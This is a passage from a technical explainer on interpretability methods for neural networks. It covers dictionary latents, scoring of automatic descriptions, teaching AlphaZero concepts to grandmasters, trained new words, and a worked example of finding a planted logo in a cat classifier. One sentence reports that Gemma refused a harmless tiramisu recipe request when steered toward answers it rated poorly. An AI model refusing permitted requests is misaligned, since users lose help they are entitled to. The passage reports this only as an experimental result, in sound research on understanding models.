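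The error can also distort experiments. If an investigator switches off a latent and passes the new reconstruction to the rest of the model, the output changes both because the latent is gone and because the error is missing. One can avoid this by subtracting only the latent's contribution from the original activation, as Li does:

**x**′ = **x** − zᵢ**d**ᵢ

where zᵢ is the value of the latent and **d**ᵢ its direction. To find out whether the error matters, the investigator can remove it instead and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. If they suffer a lot, it makes sense to train a second dictionary on the errors or to run a noise experiment on them.

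### What recurrence can show

A latent that recurs across training runs probably wasn't created by the random seed. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. However, the features in those tests occurred independently, so the tests didn't include the cases that cause absorption, where one feature implies another.

Runs that differ only in their seeds share the same texts, sparsity setting and type of dictionary, so any bias these cause can recur in every run. Every run could merge "lion" with "starts with L", because this lowers the penalty whatever the seed. The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one, so it would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even if someone could compare the two. Every run could also tilt the recipe latent by the same 13 degrees.

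A latent that fails to recur may still reflect something real, such as part of the circle for the time of year. To separate a shared bias from a feature of the model, an investigator has to change what the runs have in common, such as the texts, the sparsity setting or the type of dictionary. If a latent still appears after these changes but has no counterpart in a copy of the network with random weights, it probably reflects something the network learned, though the network may not use it.

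## Describing an unnamed feature and testing that the model uses it

A search without a concept list produces a template or a latent, but no explanation of it. The investigator still has to work out what drives it and whether the model relies on it.

### Examples from the whole range of activity

An investigator would naturally start with the inputs that activate the candidate most strongly, but these may show only a narrow part of what it responds to. A latent that activates most strongly on contracts for selling houses might respond more weakly to any legal text, and an investigator who saw only the top examples would call it a house-sale latent.

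Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the examples used to describe a latent in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded latent activations over 10 million tokens of text, showed a language model 40 short excerpts per latent with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out inactive texts, but they missed many of the weaker examples. Descriptions based on the whole range of examples covered more of them but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

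*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives a workable procedure. The investigator sorts the excerpts that activate the feature into ten groups by activation strength, writes the description using four excerpts from each group, and tests it on five from each group and 50 that don't activate the feature. Sorting photographs the same way can test a template. If the template describes a unit well, the template's output should rise steadily from the photographs that activate the unit least to those that activate it most.

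Looking at examples may teach people less about a unit than they expect. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit in an image classifier. They then showed two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activated the unit more. People were right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no examples and 50% for guessing. Synthetic images made to activate the unit helped no more than photographs did. The researchers chose the two positions where the square had the largest and smallest effect, so most other pairs of positions would be harder.

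A template can make the same prediction without a person. If a unit is linear with weights wᵢ, covering a patch with grey of value g changes its response by

Σ wᵢ(g − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the covered pixels. The investigator can compare this with the change the network actually shows.

### Automatic names and their scores

Language models usually write the descriptions of latents and then test them on new excerpts. Paulo and colleagues compared several tests, including these three:

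| Test | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Says whether a text activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens fit the description | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The costs assume 100 excerpts per latent and a mid-sized open model as the scorer. The correlations come from only 81 descriptions.

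Detection and fuzzing tests often contain equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, which makes a broad description look better than it is. Suppose a description fits 90% of the texts that activate a latent and 5% of those that don't. A scorer that follows the description gets 92.5% of a balanced test right. But if the latent is active in only one text in a thousand, it is active in fewer than 2% of the texts that fit the description. In an unbalanced test, a scorer can do well by always giving the more common answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for dictionaries, uses ten random sequences and four active ones per latent, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would usually get about 71% right.

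The layout of a test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 latents. In 91% of the active excerpts, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

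Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When he instead assumed random marks in the inactive excerpts, the rule scored 0.880, and its lead was no longer statistically clear. The language models showed no sign of using the shortcut on the few excerpts the rule got wrong. Still, a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score just as well.

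To fix this, Chen cuts the excerpts at random positions and repeats the test with descriptions shuffled among the latents. On these excerpts, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at an average of 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

Scores also depend on which excerpts are used in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the excerpts, the text collection, the describing model and the wording of the descriptions. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. With most of the tests, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random draw of excerpts overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. The average scores barely changed, so this instability didn't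 show up in them.

van der Ben and colleagues found detection the steadiest test and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because rewording a description often changed its score. This is hard to square with fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. Only about a quarter of the variance in their fuzzing scores came from lasting differences between latents when the wording changed, and a score that unreliable can't correlate with anything at much more than √0.25, or 0.5. The fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues compared with human ratings must have been more reliable, perhaps because their latents differed more from one another. Anyone who cares about a particular latent should score it on several draws of excerpts.

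### Features that resist naming

Automatic naming relies on existing words, so an unnamed feature will probably get a low score. It also wouldn't count as interpretable under Peng and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature's values to correspond to a single concept. Paulo and colleagues point out that cheap scoring makes it easy to filter out bad descriptions, and they plan to favour short ones in future. This is reasonable for cataloguing latents but could cause a search for unnamed features to miss them.

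A low score can also occur because the latent mixes unrelated things, or because the language model may have missed a simple pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found that some automatic labels were wrong. Some latents are also easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6.

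Tests that use no description can help separate these cases. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows a language model four excerpts that activate a latent to a similar degree and one that doesn't activate it, and asks it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a similar test for images in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. A program compares two new images with a set that activates a unit strongly and a set that activates it weakly, then matches each new image to a set. It measures similarity with a network trained to match human judgments. The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with those of people who did the same task, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human scores allowed. It also correctly predicted which untested units people would find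 hardest and easiest. The program let the researchers score more than 70 million units from 835 networks.

A latent with poor descriptions but a good score on one of these tests is a promising unnamed feature, since its examples share something recognisable. A latent that fails both kinds of test could be a mixture or could track something people don't notice. For example, a latent that tracks the cues to race in chest X-rays would probably fail, because radiologists can't see those cues and a similarity measure trained on human judgments may ignore them too.

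### Teaching chess players without words

People can sometimes learn a pattern from examples even if nobody can name it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with patterns from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it chooses a move. The researchers recorded a layer's activations **z**⁺ along the continuation it preferred and **z**⁻ along weaker ones. They then looked for a sparse direction **v** such that

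**v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ

at every step t, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something. This requires no labels. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

Two filters reduced the number of candidate directions. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating a direction, and tested whether it could learn to find them from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

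Four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
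| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

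Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them specific concepts. The researchers controlled for this in the student networks by teaching some of them with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks improved less. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions would have provided the same comparison for people.

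The concepts remained hard to describe. Schut and colleagues roughly summarise one as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board. They note that any description will resemble familiar ideas because its words have familiar meanings. Teaching avoids this problem, but it still leaves out whatever a student can't learn from a few examples.

### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't share. They argue that using an existing word such as "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that the model's concept matches the human one.

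One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In one experiment, researchers had Google's Gemma write several answers to each instruction and score them. They then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it would stand for whatever Gemma rated as good. Gemma's scores for its own answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" this word. In the second case, Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe. The difference in scores is small, but the method lets people explore the model's standard by using the new word in different sentences.

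In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties, such as flattery or short answers. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. They also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with a summary of the model's explanation. These summaries closed 83% of the gap, while the best single synonym closed 39%.

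Some synonyms made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model. A label can therefore work for models without meaning anything to people, so testing a description's effect on the model doesn't test whether people understand it.

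In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the property and taught it to the model. The word for "good" is closer to discovery, because Gemma's own scores defined its meaning. A similar procedure might work for a latent that is hard to name. An investigator could generate answers with and without strengthening the latent, train a word on the contrast, and check whether the word activates the latent in new prompts.

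### Testing whether the model uses it

A feature that people can describe or learn may still have no effect on the model's output. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the chess paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested for such an effect by moving AlphaZero's activations towards directions for known strategic themes. This could improve its play on puzzles about those themes, and the gain was largest for the directions that best separated new positions with the theme from those without it.

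For a latent, the simplest test is to subtract its contribution zᵢ**d**ᵢ from the activation, as Li did. If g is an output of interest, such as the score for "cat", the resulting drop is approximately

zᵢ **d**ᵢ·∇g

The latent's effect has to be compared with a control, because almost any change to the activations has some effect. Random directions of the same length are a common but weak control. In a layer of D numbers, a random direction typically changes the output by zᵢ‖∇g‖/√D. With the 2,304 numbers in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a latent whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 has 4.8 times that effect. Differences between pairs of real activations, scaled to the same length, are a harder test because they follow the directions in which the model normally varies. With 99 such controls, a latent no different from them would have the largest effect 1% of the time.

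Paulo and colleagues instead matched interventions by how much they changed the model's predictions, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe whatever the direction means. They measured how much more probable a scoring model found a description when given text written with the intervention than when given text written without it. At equal strength, trained latents scored higher than random ones. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than those with high ones, so some apparently meaningless latents may have clear effects on the output. Matching interventions by their effect on predictions tests whether that effect is coherent, whereas matching the length of the change tests how sensitive the model is to a direction.

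The change should also keep activations close to those that occur naturally. If a latent never exceeds 8 in ordinary text, setting it to 50 shows how the model handles a state it doesn't normally enter. Even setting it to zero can create an unusual combination. Suppose two latents, measured from their averages, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A common measure of how unusual an activation **x** is, allowing for correlations, is **x**ᵀΣ⁻¹**x**, where Σ is the covariance matrix. This gives 1.05 for (1, 1) but 5.26 for (0, 1), although 0 and 1 are each ordinary values on their own. Replacing the latent's value with one from a similar real input often avoids such combinations.

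A final check is to predict the model's behaviour on inputs not used in the search. The investigator records a latent's value on new texts, uses the formula above to predict how much each output will change without the latent, and then removes it to test the predictions. The latent doesn't need a name for this. If the predictions fail, the latent may affect the output only in some contexts, or other latents may carry the same information.

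### A planted logo, with noise and a dictionary together

Noise and dictionaries can make up for each other's weaknesses. A dictionary may separate the patterns that an average of noise blends together, and noise can show which pixels drive a latent.

As a simplified version of the veterinary logo example, suppose a classifier was trained on 32-by-32 colour photographs in which every cat picture had a small logo in one corner, and the investigator doesn't know about the logos. The combined procedure is a proposal, and the numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

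The investigator first averages the noise images that the network labels "cat" and, separately, those it doesn't. This step worked for Borji and Lin's planted patches. The logo should appear as a sharp mark, but whiskers would blur because their position varies between pictures, so the average doesn't show whether the network also uses them.

Next, the investigator trains a dictionary on a hidden layer. Since the logo and whiskers always occur together in cat pictures, training would favour a single merged latent, as it did with French and questions. The investigator could break this link, without knowing about the logo, by covering random parts of the photographs. Some pictures would then show only the logo and others only the whiskers, so the merged latent could no longer reconstruct them all. A large dictionary might still keep the merged latent as an extra.

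The investigator then estimates a template for each latent by adding weak noise to photographs and averaging the noise, weighted by the latent's activity. If the true template explains half the variance in the latent's response to the noise, the estimate needs about 26,000 noisy images to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. A template with both a corner mark and a blurred face would suggest that the latent still combines two features.

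The templates should add up. By the chain rule, the average gradient of the cat score s is

E[∇s] = Σⱼ E[(∂s/∂zⱼ)∇zⱼ] + the part that passes through the dictionary's error

Suppose s is twice the logo latent plus the whisker latent, and the two latents' templates have equal length and don't overlap. The classifier's template then has a cosine of 0.89 with the logo's template and 0.45 with the whiskers'. If the weighted sum of the latents' templates doesn't reproduce the classifier's template, something outside those latents also affects the answer.

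Removing the latents one at a time shows how much each matters. Suppose the network answers "cat" when the score exceeds 5:

| Input | Logo latent | Whisker latent | Cat score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph with logo | 3 | 2 | 8 | cat |
| Same, logo latent removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | not cat |
| Same, whisker latent removed | 3 | 0 | 6 | cat |
| Truck photograph with logo pasted in | 3 | 0 | 6 | cat |

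Painting over the corner of the cat photograph is a check that doesn't depend on the dictionary. If this lowers the score by 6 and removing the logo latent does too, the latent accounts for the whole effect. If removing the latent lowers the score by only 4, a third of the logo's effect doesn't pass through that latent. The last row of the table is a prediction about new inputs, similar to Borji and Lin's test with patched zeros.

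### Choosing a method

The best method depends mostly on what the investigator can access and whether they already have a candidate. The trial counts below hold if the response is linear and the target cosine is 0.9.

| Access and inputs | Question | Method | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only, small images with a fixed layout | Which pixels drive a decision? | Average noise by response | 5,200 trials for 784 pixels, 20,600 for 3,072 |
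| Inputs and outputs only, text | Which words matter in a given sentence? | Randomise words in fixed slots | 810 trials for ten slots with 20 words each |
| Weights, images | What drives a unit or latent near real photographs? | Average gradients over noisy photographs | Often tens to thousands of gradients |
| Activations from many inputs, no candidate | What might the model represent? | Use a public dictionary or train one | Minutes for a small text collection, billions of tokens for a large dictionary |
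| Activations and labelled examples | Does the model represent a named concept? | Difference of averages or a probe | About 100 or more labelled examples |
| Weights and a candidate | Does the model use it? | Remove or swap it and compare with controls | About 100 runs per input |
| A candidate that no description fits | Can people learn or refer to it? | Teach it with examples or train a new word | Hours of expert time, or about 2,000 training answers |

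An investigator without access to the weights or activations can't remove a latent but can still edit inputs. If a template predicts that covering one corner will change the answer and covering the others won't, and the prediction holds on new photographs, the model evidently relies on something in that corner.
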